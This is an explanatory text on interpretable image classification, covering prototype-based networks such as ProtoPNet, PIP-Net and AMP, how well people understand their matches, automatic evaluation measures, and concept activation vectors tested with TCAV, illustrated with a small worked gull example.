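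Cross-entropy penalises low probabilities for the correct species, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own species, averaged over all training images. Keeping it low ensures that most images contain at least one patch near a prototype of their species. The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of other species, with a minus sign, so minimising it pushes patches away from those prototypes. In the gull example, the photograph at (1, 0) contributes 0.04 to the cluster average and −2 to the separation average.

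At the end of this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers, and there may be no photograph with exactly those activations. An earlier design used a decoder, an extra network that turns activations back into pictures, but it failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet instead has a second stage, called projection, which replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from any training photograph of the same species. The user can then look at the photograph that contains the patch. To decide which pixels to show, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, which produces a kind of heat map, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

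In the gull network, h2 is always 0 or 1, so no photograph has the activations of the gull prototype, (1, 0.2). Projection moves the prototype to the nearest gull photographs, at (1, 0). The bird away from water now matches it perfectly, and the similarity rises from 3.26 to 9.21.

Projection can change the logits. Before projection, a gull on water, at (1, 1), had a logit of 0.59 for "gull" and 0.22 for "other bird". Afterwards, it is exactly 1 away from both prototypes, and both logits are 0.35. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct answer if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest logits are far enough apart. But with ten prototypes per species, the gap must be at least 13.9, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one between the two species. The theorem therefore doesn't cover close decisions, which are the ones people are most likely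 to want explained.

In stage three, the software adjusts only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero. This is meant to avoid explanations such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker". The original design discourages negative weights but doesn't rule them out, although *This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), describes the weights as strictly positive.

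### What later designs change

The 2,000 prototypes are too many for anyone to review, and some are redundant because closely related species share features. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the path ends in a prediction. A tree for gulls might test for a white head and then, if there is one, for grey wings, so the path shows that the prediction requires both marks. ProtoTree needs about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and had higher accuracy on birds and cars.

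A path through a tree can also consist mostly of things the photograph lacks. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) regard decisions based on absence as a weakness of earlier designs. Their alternative, ProtoPool, keeps the weighted sum but lets species share a pool of prototypes. The network learns during training which prototypes to assign to each species.

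ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage prototypes that show background. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains that the new score rewards a large gap between a prototype's highest and average similarity over the image. Suppose a prototype of blue sky scores 5 at 40 of the image's 49 positions and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 4.1, so the gap is only 0.9. A prototype of a head that scores 5 at two positions and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.2 and a gap of 4.8.

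PIP-Net (2023) uses the channels of its last convolutional layer as prototypes instead of keeping a separate list, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes. Each channel has one activation at every position. At each position, a softmax rescales the activations so that they add up to 1. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), this forces each patch to belong to a single prototype. The network then takes each channel's maximum over all positions and adds up these maxima using non-negative weights.

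Prototypes in PIP-Net can only add evidence for a class. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which uses a version with 768 prototypes, gives case-based reasoning as the purpose of this restriction. The restriction also lets the network abstain, because every class score stays low if no prototype matches well. Classes defined by an absence are harder to handle because the network must find something present as evidence for them. For example, Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for ankle fracture X-rays that learned a prototype for healthy cases in a region where fractures are common.

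Another problem is prototype collapse, in which several prototypes of a class represent the same part. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this to the cross-entropy term, which late in training tends to pull all the activations of a class towards a single point, along with the prototypes. Their design, AMP, represents each class by directions that must stay at right angles to each other, so two of them can't coincide. Training also deactivates directions that a class doesn't need, and most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes.

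*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the prototypes before training starts. Each species gets its own five channels. The network reduces a photograph to a list of each channel's maximum value and compares that list with one fixed target per species. A species' target has equal values in its own channels and zeros everywhere else. The network predicts the species whose target is nearest. Only the layers that produce the channels are trained, so training takes a single stage and needs no cluster or separation loss terms.

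These changes weaken the link between prototypes and stored examples. ProtoPNet compares the input with the activations of a particular training patch. In PIP-Net, AMP and OPAL, a prototype is a channel or a direction, illustrated afterwards with patches that respond strongly to it. The network never compares the input with those patches. A concept vector is also a direction in a layer's space, so the main remaining difference is that these networks learn their directions as part of the classifier, without labelled examples of a concept.

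### Prototypes for a network that is already trained

All of these designs require training a new network or retraining an old one. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* describes a method that keeps the trained layers and discards only the final classifier. Its prototypes are k-means centres, and a new image gets the class of the nearest one. With a standard image network called ResNet34, the method's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all seven datasets. In the same comparison, 61% of the prototypes in a whole-image version of ProtoPNet for handwritten digits were not the closest prototype to any training image, while every k-means prototype was the closest to at least one.

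The paper acknowledges that the result is a new model and not strictly a post-hoc explanation. Two classifiers that are both right 85% of the time can be wrong about different images. Anyone who uses the prototypes to explain the original network would therefore also need to know the new model's fidelity, or how often its predictions match the original's, as with any surrogate.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) adds patch prototypes to a network whose convolutional layers stay frozen. It learns a list of typical patch activations, called a codebook, by repeatedly assigning each patch to the most similar entry and moving that entry closer to its assigned patches. It then trains a new final layer that works much like PIP-Net's. Because the frozen layers need no adjustment, each training pass through the bird data takes about half as long as it would if the full network were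 being trained.

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) is a post-hoc method, so it explains a trained classifier without changing it. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) use "prototype" to mean a typical way of reaching a prediction. For every training image of a class, PCX uses a feature attribution method to give each neuron in a hidden layer a relevance score. It treats each neuron as a concept, such as "feather" or "water". It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the images' lists of scores, and the centre of each distribution is a prototype. PCX illustrates each prototype with the training image whose scores are closest to it.

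The user sees how a new image's relevance scores differ from those of the nearest prototype. One simple relevance score is the activation multiplied by its gradient. The gull away from water has the activations (1, 0) and the gradient (3, 1), so its relevance scores are (3, 0). If four in five training gulls were on water, and PCX fitted one distribution to them, the prototype would be the centre of that distribution, (3, 0.8). The difference is (0, −0.8), so the network relied on the two marks as much as usual and on water less than usual.

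The comparison shows users what is normal, which a list of scores for one image does not. Dreyer and colleagues used it to inspect ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that some prototypes for the class "tiger cat" showed tigers and some for "passenger car" showed buses. Other prototypes revealed that networks relied on misleading cues, such as tennis balls for certain dogs and fences for white wolves.

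### The cost in accuracy

Requiring a network to decide by comparing patches could make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six underlying networks on cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version for four of them, and 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate for the other two, which were older designs. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best specialised classifiers of the time, but the combined explanation draws on 6,000 prototypes.

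The designs of 2026 report small losses or even gains on the same bird dataset:

| Design | Underlying network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet | VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| AMP | ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% |
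| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |

The right-hand column shows why these gains call for caution. The ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 72.6% in one paper and 85.1% in another, and that difference is larger than any effect of prototypes in the table. OPAL gains 8.2 points with this network but still scores below the ordinary ResNet-50 in the other two papers. The papers differ in image size, cropping and earlier training. AMP, for instance, uses larger, cropped images and a ResNet-50 already trained on a collection of nature photographs. Comparisons between prototype designs have similar problems. Carretero and colleagues list 79.2% for ProtoPNet beside a ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, but that figure matches the 2018 result with the much older ResNet-34.

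Earlier part-prototype networks did poorly on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. ProtoQuant reached 77.9% accuracy on them with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It lost about 1.3 percentage points with a larger convolutional network and 0.6 with a vision transformer.

Accuracy also depends on how many prototypes the explanation may use. With its full codebook, ProtoQuant classified 87.8% of the birds correctly. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each species, accuracy fell to 67.2%, and further training brought it back to 86.1%. On these datasets, building in prototypes seems to lower accuracy by a few percentage points at most, but using only a few prototypes to explain a frozen network may lower it by about twenty.

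### What a comparison adds to a score for each pixel

A heat map of the woodpecker could highlight the same head and wing as ProtoPNet, but it wouldn't show the stored patches the network had matched them with. A user who sees these patches can object that the two wings look nothing alike, or notice that the "head" prototype is a piece of tree trunk. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of species usually represented background, and that they could remove such prototypes automatically.

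In a built-in design, the network also uses the comparison to compute its answer. The last step is a weighted sum, so if the wing match has a weight of 1, losing it would lower the woodpecker's logit by exactly 4.392. Attribution scores offer no such guarantee, as the gull's grey wings showed.

This exactness applies to the similarity scores, not the pixels. Painting over the wing might also change the activations at the head, because each position in the grid depends on a wide area of the photograph. The convolutional layers that produce those activations are an ordinary deep network, and ProtoPNet doesn't explain how they work. Two patches count as similar when their activations are close, but as Elhadri and colleagues note, the score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture made them similar.

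## Whether people see the similarity that the network measures

The gull network's hidden layer maps a white-headed bird with brown wings and an all-brown bird to the same point. If a prototype network used this layer and stored the white-headed bird as a prototype, the all-brown bird would match it perfectly, with a similarity score of 9.21, while a gull away from water would score only 0.69. But most people would probably say the gull looks more like the stored bird, because both have white heads.

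A prototype explanation shows two pictures and leaves the viewer to work out what they have in common. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe a "semantic gap" between similarity in a layer's space and visual similarity in the pictures, and argue that this gap can make the explanations misleading.

Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, reported that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) describes exceptions in the same collection of birds. One prototype showed the neck of a rusty blackbird, but its best matches in new photographs were sometimes necks, sometimes eyes and sometimes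 beaks. In a network trained on everyday objects, a prototype that showed a snowmobile's skis also matched wheels, tracks and entire vehicles. Someone who sees a prototype with only one of its matches can easily find an explanation that the next match contradicts.

Training does little to make a network match patches as a person would. ProtoPNet's cluster cost rewards closeness in the layer's space, regardless of what the patches show. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta (2023) suspects that the main cause of the semantic gap is that earlier designs encourage interpretability only at the class level.

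Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes in which each class consisted of three simple shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. Ideally, each shape would have become a prototype, but all the prototypes for one class showed background, and the network was still highly accurate. In a simpler version, each class had two shapes that appeared in no other class. The two prototypes for each class showed much the same thing, because recognising one shape was enough to identify the class.

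### Small changes to the picture

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on images altered in ways that people barely notice. Faint noise computed to mislead the network could move a prototype's best match to an unrelated part of the picture. JPEG compression, which most digital photographs undergo, could sharply lower the similarity scores.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula contributes to the problem because the score changes fastest near a perfect match. If compression lowers a gull's first activation from 1 to 0.9, the gull's squared distance from the prototype at (1,0) rises from 0 to 0.01, and its score falls from 9.21 to log(1.01/0.0101) = 4.61. The miniature ProtoPNet still classifies the bird as a gull by a wide margin, but the score, which a user would read as the strength of the resemblance, has halved.

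These experiments show that users shouldn't trust matched patches without question. They don't show that prototypes make a network less reliable, because ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to crafted noise. Hoffmann and colleagues ask practitioners to keep this shortcoming in mind rather than abandon prototypes.

Larger changes can also alter the matches. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three was a piece of background from a photograph of another species. The same changes didn't affect the path through a ProtoTree. The researchers suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes may be further apart because there are fewer of them, but did not test this.

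### What people make of the matches

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) argue in *HIVE* that explanations meant to support human decisions should be understandable and should help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They designed a task for each requirement and tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heat-map methods on nearly 1,000 participants. They found that the explanations made people trust predictions even when these were wrong, and were not distinct enough for people to tell which predictions were right.

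This is unsurprising because ProtoPNet finds the best-matching patch for every prototype in every photograph, so a wrong answer comes with rows of matched patches just as a right one does. The matches can also be unconvincing. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from the study in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that a person may see as unrelated.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises the design of these tests. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot from person to person. The design also assumed that every prototype makes sense on its own. The tests grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although many of these networks compare an image with all prototypes at once and use the scores to classify it.

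The first objection is a good reason not to rely on small differences between ratings, but it doesn't explain why people failed to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Hiding the scores could explain part of that failure, but scores like those in the ProtoTree example would not have helped much, since even the unconvincing matches scored close to 1.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran a smaller study with 15 people and ten classes of everyday objects. Participants first saw only the prototypes and had to guess the class. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, compared with 10% for random guessing. ProtoTree did worse because the prototypes along a path can come from other classes. The path for snowmobiles, for example, looked more like an aeroplane until the last prototype, which contained snow.

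When participants then judged each prototype separately, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's entirely useful for identifying the class. The two results for ProtoPNet are compatible, because a few prototypes that show most of a snowmobile are enough to identify the class, even if the others show only snow. Guessing the class is therefore a weak test of the individual comparisons in an explanation.

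### Boxes that mark the wrong region

ProtoPNet can draw the rectangle around a match in the wrong place. It locates the match by enlarging a grid of similarity scores to the size of the image, which assumes that each grid position describes only the corresponding patch. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, point out that in many current networks each position can depend on the entire image. A match that appears to come from a bird's head may partly come from the branch the bird is sitting on.

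A benchmark for spatial misalignment tests this by changing the picture only outside the rectangle. If the rectangle contains everything that matters, the similarity score should stay the same. The tester measures the relative change

|s − s′| / s

where s is the score before the change and s′ is the score after it. A fall from 6.5 to 5.2 would be a change of 20%, which must have come from outside the rectangle. The tester also checks how far the rectangle itself moves. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such simplified measures do not work well for comparing different networks.

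Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) applied a version of this test to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They used faint noise, which should make the images less unfamiliar than the grey patches used in many deletion tests do. They also replaced the enlarged map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. The PRP maps were most reliable for PIP-Net. For ProtoPNet, they missed some of the wider area that influenced the match, and they were even less reliable for ProtoPool.

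More precise maps may not be easier to understand, either. For one prototype of a red-breasted merganser, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP highlighted the beak while ProtoPNet's rectangle showed the back of the head.

ProtoMask, the design by Meinert and colleagues, uses a segmentation program to divide the photograph into regions. The network processes a crop around each region separately, so a match can't depend on anything outside its crop. ProtoMask classified 73.0% of the birds correctly with one segmentation program and 60.1% with another, compared with 63.5% for ProtoPNet on uncropped photographs. The regions vary from one photograph to the next, which makes it harder to learn prototypes that always stand for the same part.

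### Measuring prototypes automatically

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures instead. Schlinge and colleagues calculated 22 such measures on up to four image collections. Their networks were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than those in the original papers, partly because the researchers used similar settings for all three designs. The results may therefore understate how well each design can perform with careful tuning.

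Purity is the fraction of a prototype's patches that overlap with the same labelled part of the object. If nine of a prototype's ten closest patches include the beak, its purity is 0.9. A high value means that the closest patches mostly show the same part, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the beak's colour or its shape. PIP-Net's original evaluation measured purity only on the ten closest training images, but a user who wants an explanation for a new photograph may see a much weaker match.

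Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency across images by recording which labelled parts each prototype's marked region covered over the entire test set. Consistency was low for all three designs and only slightly better for PIP-Net, even though its purity had looked good. A prototype that seemed to stand for one part in a single photograph usually covered several parts across the test set. Like purity, the measure requires photographs with labelled parts, so the researchers could use it only for the birds.

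Stability under noise is easier to measure because it requires no labels. Schlinge and colleagues simultaneously raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5% and added a small colour shift, noise, blur and JPEG compression. They recorded how much each prototype's score changed and how far its best match moved. By the formula above, the compressed gull's score, which fell from 9.21 to 4.61, would have changed by 50%.

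PIP-Net was the most stable, as expected, because its training uses two altered versions of each image and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. But a stable prototype isn't necessarily meaningful, since one that always responds to blue sky could easily pass the test.

The distance between prototypes is meant to show whether they represent different things. Schlinge and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 0 for two prototypes in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. In the gull network, the prototypes at (1,0) and (1,1) have a distance of 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29, although both show the same kind of gull, one away from water and the other on it. Distances were small in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, which suggests that many of their prototypes carry similar information. A large distance would be weaker evidence that people see a difference,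 because it is measured in the same space, where distances may not match human judgement.

The number of active prototypes measures how much evidence the network uses. Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that photograph. The results for birds were:

| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes in the network | Active prototypes per photograph |
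|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

About 99.3% of the weights in ProtoPNet's final layer were practically zero, which leaves an average of 14 prototypes per species, so a user wouldn't have to read 1,348 rows to understand one prediction. The number is that large because most of the prototypes respond to almost any bird. A low number wouldn't guarantee that an explanation is easy to understand, because a network could use three prototypes that each mix several parts.

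### Redundant prototypes and the cost of having fewer

Even 14 prototypes are too many if they repeat each other. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes in the explanation for the western grebe showed the neck. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a ProtoPNet in which five of the ten American goldfinch prototypes showed background. Repeated prototypes of the same part make a decision look better supported than it is, because a user may count each one as a separate reason.

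Lin and Wright propose two measures for this problem. Coverage is the harmonic mean of the share of prototypes that show a labelled part and the share of labelled parts that at least one prototype shows, so it is low if either share is low. Suppose five of a species' ten prototypes show the same part, the other five show background, and the dataset labels 15 parts. The shares are 5/10 and 1/15, and Coverage is 0.12. The second measure, Diversity, falls when prototypes assigned to the same part overlap, or when most prototypes are assigned to a few parts.

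In a comparison on birds, ProtoPNet had a Coverage of 0.443, a Diversity of 0.152 and an accuracy of 76.1%. DAPL, the researchers' own design, had a Coverage of 0.596, a Diversity of 0.427 and an accuracy of 81.7%. PixPNet had the highest Diversity, 0.450, but a Coverage of only 0.250, so its prototypes were varied but often failed to match the labelled parts of a bird.

Using fewer prototypes can reduce redundancy. According to Elhadri and colleagues, people can review a smaller set more easily, but a larger set lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number. With about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, ProtoPool was 2.9 percentage points less accurate on birds and had the most background in its marked regions. On cars, it was slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet, perhaps because different car models share simple parts such as tyres.

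The conflict can be avoided, since PIP-Net had by far the fewest active prototypes per bird photograph and the highest accuracy of the three designs. Removing prototypes after training is less promising. When Schlinge and colleagues used ProtoPNet's automatic method for removing background prototypes on the birds, it deleted about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, but the marked regions still contained about as much background as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

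### Repairs and the faults they address

Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and selected 53 for their survey, including 45 that present or apply methods. They conclude that the main problem is the number and quality of the prototypes. They also found that training is complicated, that separate training runs can produce different prototypes, and that most of the research concerns images. None of the 53 papers offered solutions to the problems the survey lists under safety and practical use. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype-based networks are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanations.

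The survey lists proposed repairs for many of the faults. The table combines some of these repairs with those by Jia, Lin, Meinert and their colleagues.

| Fault | Repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One patch doesn't show what the matches have in common | ProtoConcepts displays several patches for each prototype | Users must still infer the common feature |
| The score mixes colour with shape and texture | LucidPPN learns colour separately | Shape and texture remain mixed |
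| A prototype shows a misleading cue | ProtoPDebug lets people flag it and penalises the network for learning it again | Poor feedback can lower accuracy |
| People find the prototypes meaningless | R3 selects and retrains prototypes using a model of human preferences | Ambiguous prototypes are hard to judge |
| Several prototypes show the same part | AMP keeps a class's prototypes at right angles, and DAPL gives each one its own attention component | Distinct prototypes may still lack a clear meaning |
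| The marked region omits relevant pixels | ProtoMask processes separate crops | Regions vary between photographs |

People can usefully review a prototype even if they don't fully understand it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned to recognise coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor can see that a patch has nothing to do with the lesion without knowing whether the network responds to its colour or its outline. But people may also reject a useful feature because it looks strange to them.

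The most direct way to find out what a match depends on is to change one property of the picture, such as its colour, and see whether the prototype still responds. The survey recommends this because the result comes from the network itself. A separate language model could describe the match as "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring", but the network may have used something else.

The right angles between prototype directions in AMP don't solve the problem on their own, because they don't determine which direction stands for the head and which for the wing. Suppose a patch has the activations (3,4) and a class has two prototype directions along the axes. The evidence from each direction is the square of the patch's coordinate along it, so the total is 9 + 16 = 25. If both directions turn together until the first points straight at the patch, the evidence becomes 25 + 0. The total is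 the same, but all of it now comes from the first direction.

Jia and colleagues add two penalties to make the directions more meaningful. One penalizes a direction for responding to a large area of the photograph, and the other penalizes different directions for responding to the same area. On a consistency measure for birds, ProtoPNet scored 56.0 and AMP scored 76.8. AMP scored 65.0 without the right angles and 73.2 without the penalty for responding to a large area. These scores can't be compared with those of Schlinge and colleagues, who adapted the measure.

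Jia and colleagues also tested AMP on 50 people, who rated it above ProtoPNet and one other prototype design. Participants rated how distinct the marked parts were, whether the evidence was enough to recognise the object, and whether the explanation had unnecessary parts. These are largely the qualities that AMP's constraints and penalties were meant to produce. The ratings do not show whether people agree with the individual matches or can tell AMP's correct predictions from its mistakes.

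The evidence for DAPL and ProtoMask comes from accuracy and automatic measures. ProtoPDebug and R3 use human judgements during training, but this doesn't test whether people who didn't help choose the prototypes will understand them. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers consider trials with domain experts on real tasks the best way to assess explanations, but rarely run them because of the cost and effort.

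## Concept vectors learned from labelled examples

Concept vectors let people name a feature first and then test whether the network's output depends on it, so they don't have to guess what matching pictures have in common. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) and a method for testing with them, TCAV. They reason that networks compute with pixels and activations while people think in terms such as "striped" or "curly", so an explanation has to translate between the two. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. The examples don't have to come from the training data, and the concept can be one the developers didn't consider when they trained the network.

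### From example pictures to a score

In the zebra example, the probe dataset consists of the photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The researcher runs all of them through the network, records the activations in one layer, and fits a linear classifier to those activations. The classifier places a flat boundary in the layer's space that separates the striped examples from the random ones as well as possible. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

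The researcher now turns to photographs of zebras. For each one, software computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations and combines it with the CAV:

S(x) = ∇z(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for the photograph x, z is the zebra logit as a function of those activations, and v is the CAV. The sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 87 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.87.

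In the gull network, let the concept be "gull plumage", meaning a white head and grey wings. Birds with this plumage are at (1,0) and (1,1) in the hidden layer, depending on whether there is water behind them, and other birds are at (0,0) and (0,1). The boundary that leaves the widest gap runs halfway between the two groups, so the CAV is (1,0). The logit z = 3h1 + h2 − 1 has gradient (3,1) everywhere. The sensitivity is therefore 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1.

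The concept "water" has the CAV (0,1) and a sensitivity of 1, so its TCAV score is also 1, even though plumage counts for three times as much. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. It can also miss a concept for the same reason as the plain gradient. If we treat the three inputs of the either-mark network as the layer, "white head" has a sensitivity of 0 for birds that already have both marks, and a TCAV score of 0. A variant based on integrated gradients would avoid this.

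The accuracy of the linear classifier shows how well a layer represents the concept. Suppose the concept is "white head" and the probe dataset contains equal numbers of all combinations of head and wings. In the gull network's input layer, a classifier can separate white heads from other heads perfectly. In the hidden layer, a white-headed bird without grey wings is at the same point as a bird with neither mark, so no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. In two standard image networks, Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate in every layer, while objects and people became easier in later ones.

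Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, which they treat as the score of a meaningless concept. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. For related concepts, they replace the random photographs with pictures of the alternatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped". The resulting direction represents what distinguishes stripes from the other patterns.

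### The first experiments

Many of the results for the two image networks matched common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others revealed biases, such as the importance of "female" for aprons, although the networks hadn't been trained to predict gender. Small probe datasets were sometimes enough: with 30 pictures per concept, "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested, which fitted an earlier finding that a network's picture of a dumbbell included an arm.

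Plausible results like these don't show that the scores are correct, so Kim and colleagues built a test with a partly known answer. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the picture.

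All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and TCAV gave "picture" a higher score than "caption" in each case. For cucumbers, the networks trained with more misleading captions relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores rose as well. This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, but the two concepts were easy to separate because the researchers made the caption examples by shuffling all the other pixels, which removed any recognisable objects.

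They also asked 50 people to judge the same networks from heat maps. Each participant saw four photographs at a time with their heat maps, then rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. Participants correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against using heat maps for this purpose, but participants weren't shown the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand those better.

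In a medical test, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its reliance on this sign is a plausible cause. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the sign less weight. But signs of the same disease tend to appear in the same eyes, so a CAV for one sign may partly represent another.

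### Concepts that occur together

Suppose every example of gull plumage in the probe dataset shows a bird on water, at (1,1), and every other bird is on land, at (0,0). The widest gap between the two groups now runs diagonally, and the CAV for "gull plumage" is (1,1)/√2. Suppose also that a different network has the same hidden layer but the logit z = h2 − 0.5, which depends only on water. Its gradient is (0,1), so its sensitivity to "gull plumage" is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for every photograph. The TCAV score for "gull plumage" is therefore 1, even though this network's output does not depend on plumage.

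The significance test doesn't catch the error, because every new random set of land birds without the plumage would give the same direction and a score of 1. Adding birds on water without the plumage, at (0,1), fixes it. The CAV becomes (1,0) and the sensitivity falls to 0. The counterexamples therefore need to include the things that usually accompany the concept.

Kim and colleagues suggest checking a CAV by sorting other pictures by how closely their activations align with it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the examples included suits. In the gull case, a gull on land and an empty stretch of water would both have an alignment of 0.71, which would reveal the problem. But the check works only if the researcher happens to sort pictures in which the two features occur separately.

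In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in networks that classify skin lesions. They trained one network on images without any microscope artefact, a mark like the edge of a lens. They then computed CAVs on images with the artefact added, increasing how often it appeared with melanoma, a skin cancer. The network couldn't have learned to use the artefact as a sign of melanoma, but the CAV scores stayed high throughout. In a second test, ordinary CAVs assigned between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance to a timestamp that no network had seen in training, depending on how often it appeared together with the microscope artefact. An equal division among the 18 artefacts and classes would have given the timestamp 5.6%.

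### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

Two probe datasets can label the same concept but show it in different contexts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using labelled photographs from ADE20k and, separately, from Pascal. They first approximated the network's predictions as weighted sums of the concepts present in each photograph. The most important concepts for a hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road with Pascal. When they used another method to assign concepts to 123 individual neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets.

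The CAVs also differed. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two vectors for each of 32 concepts by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.08 and was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, so this average indicates very little agreement.

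The linear classifiers worked well, ranking a randomly chosen picture with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But in a layer with hundreds of activations, many directions separate the same pictures, and the one a classifier finds depends on what else varies between them. For example, dogs appeared in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those from ADE20k.

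Different directions don't always give different TCAV scores. The two CAVs for gull plumage, (1,0) and (1,1)/√2, have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and both give a score of 1 in the original gull network. But in the network that uses only water, one gives 0 and the other gives 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets with concept labels exist. They tested TCAV on only one network with one pair of datasets, so the average of 0.08 may not be typical.

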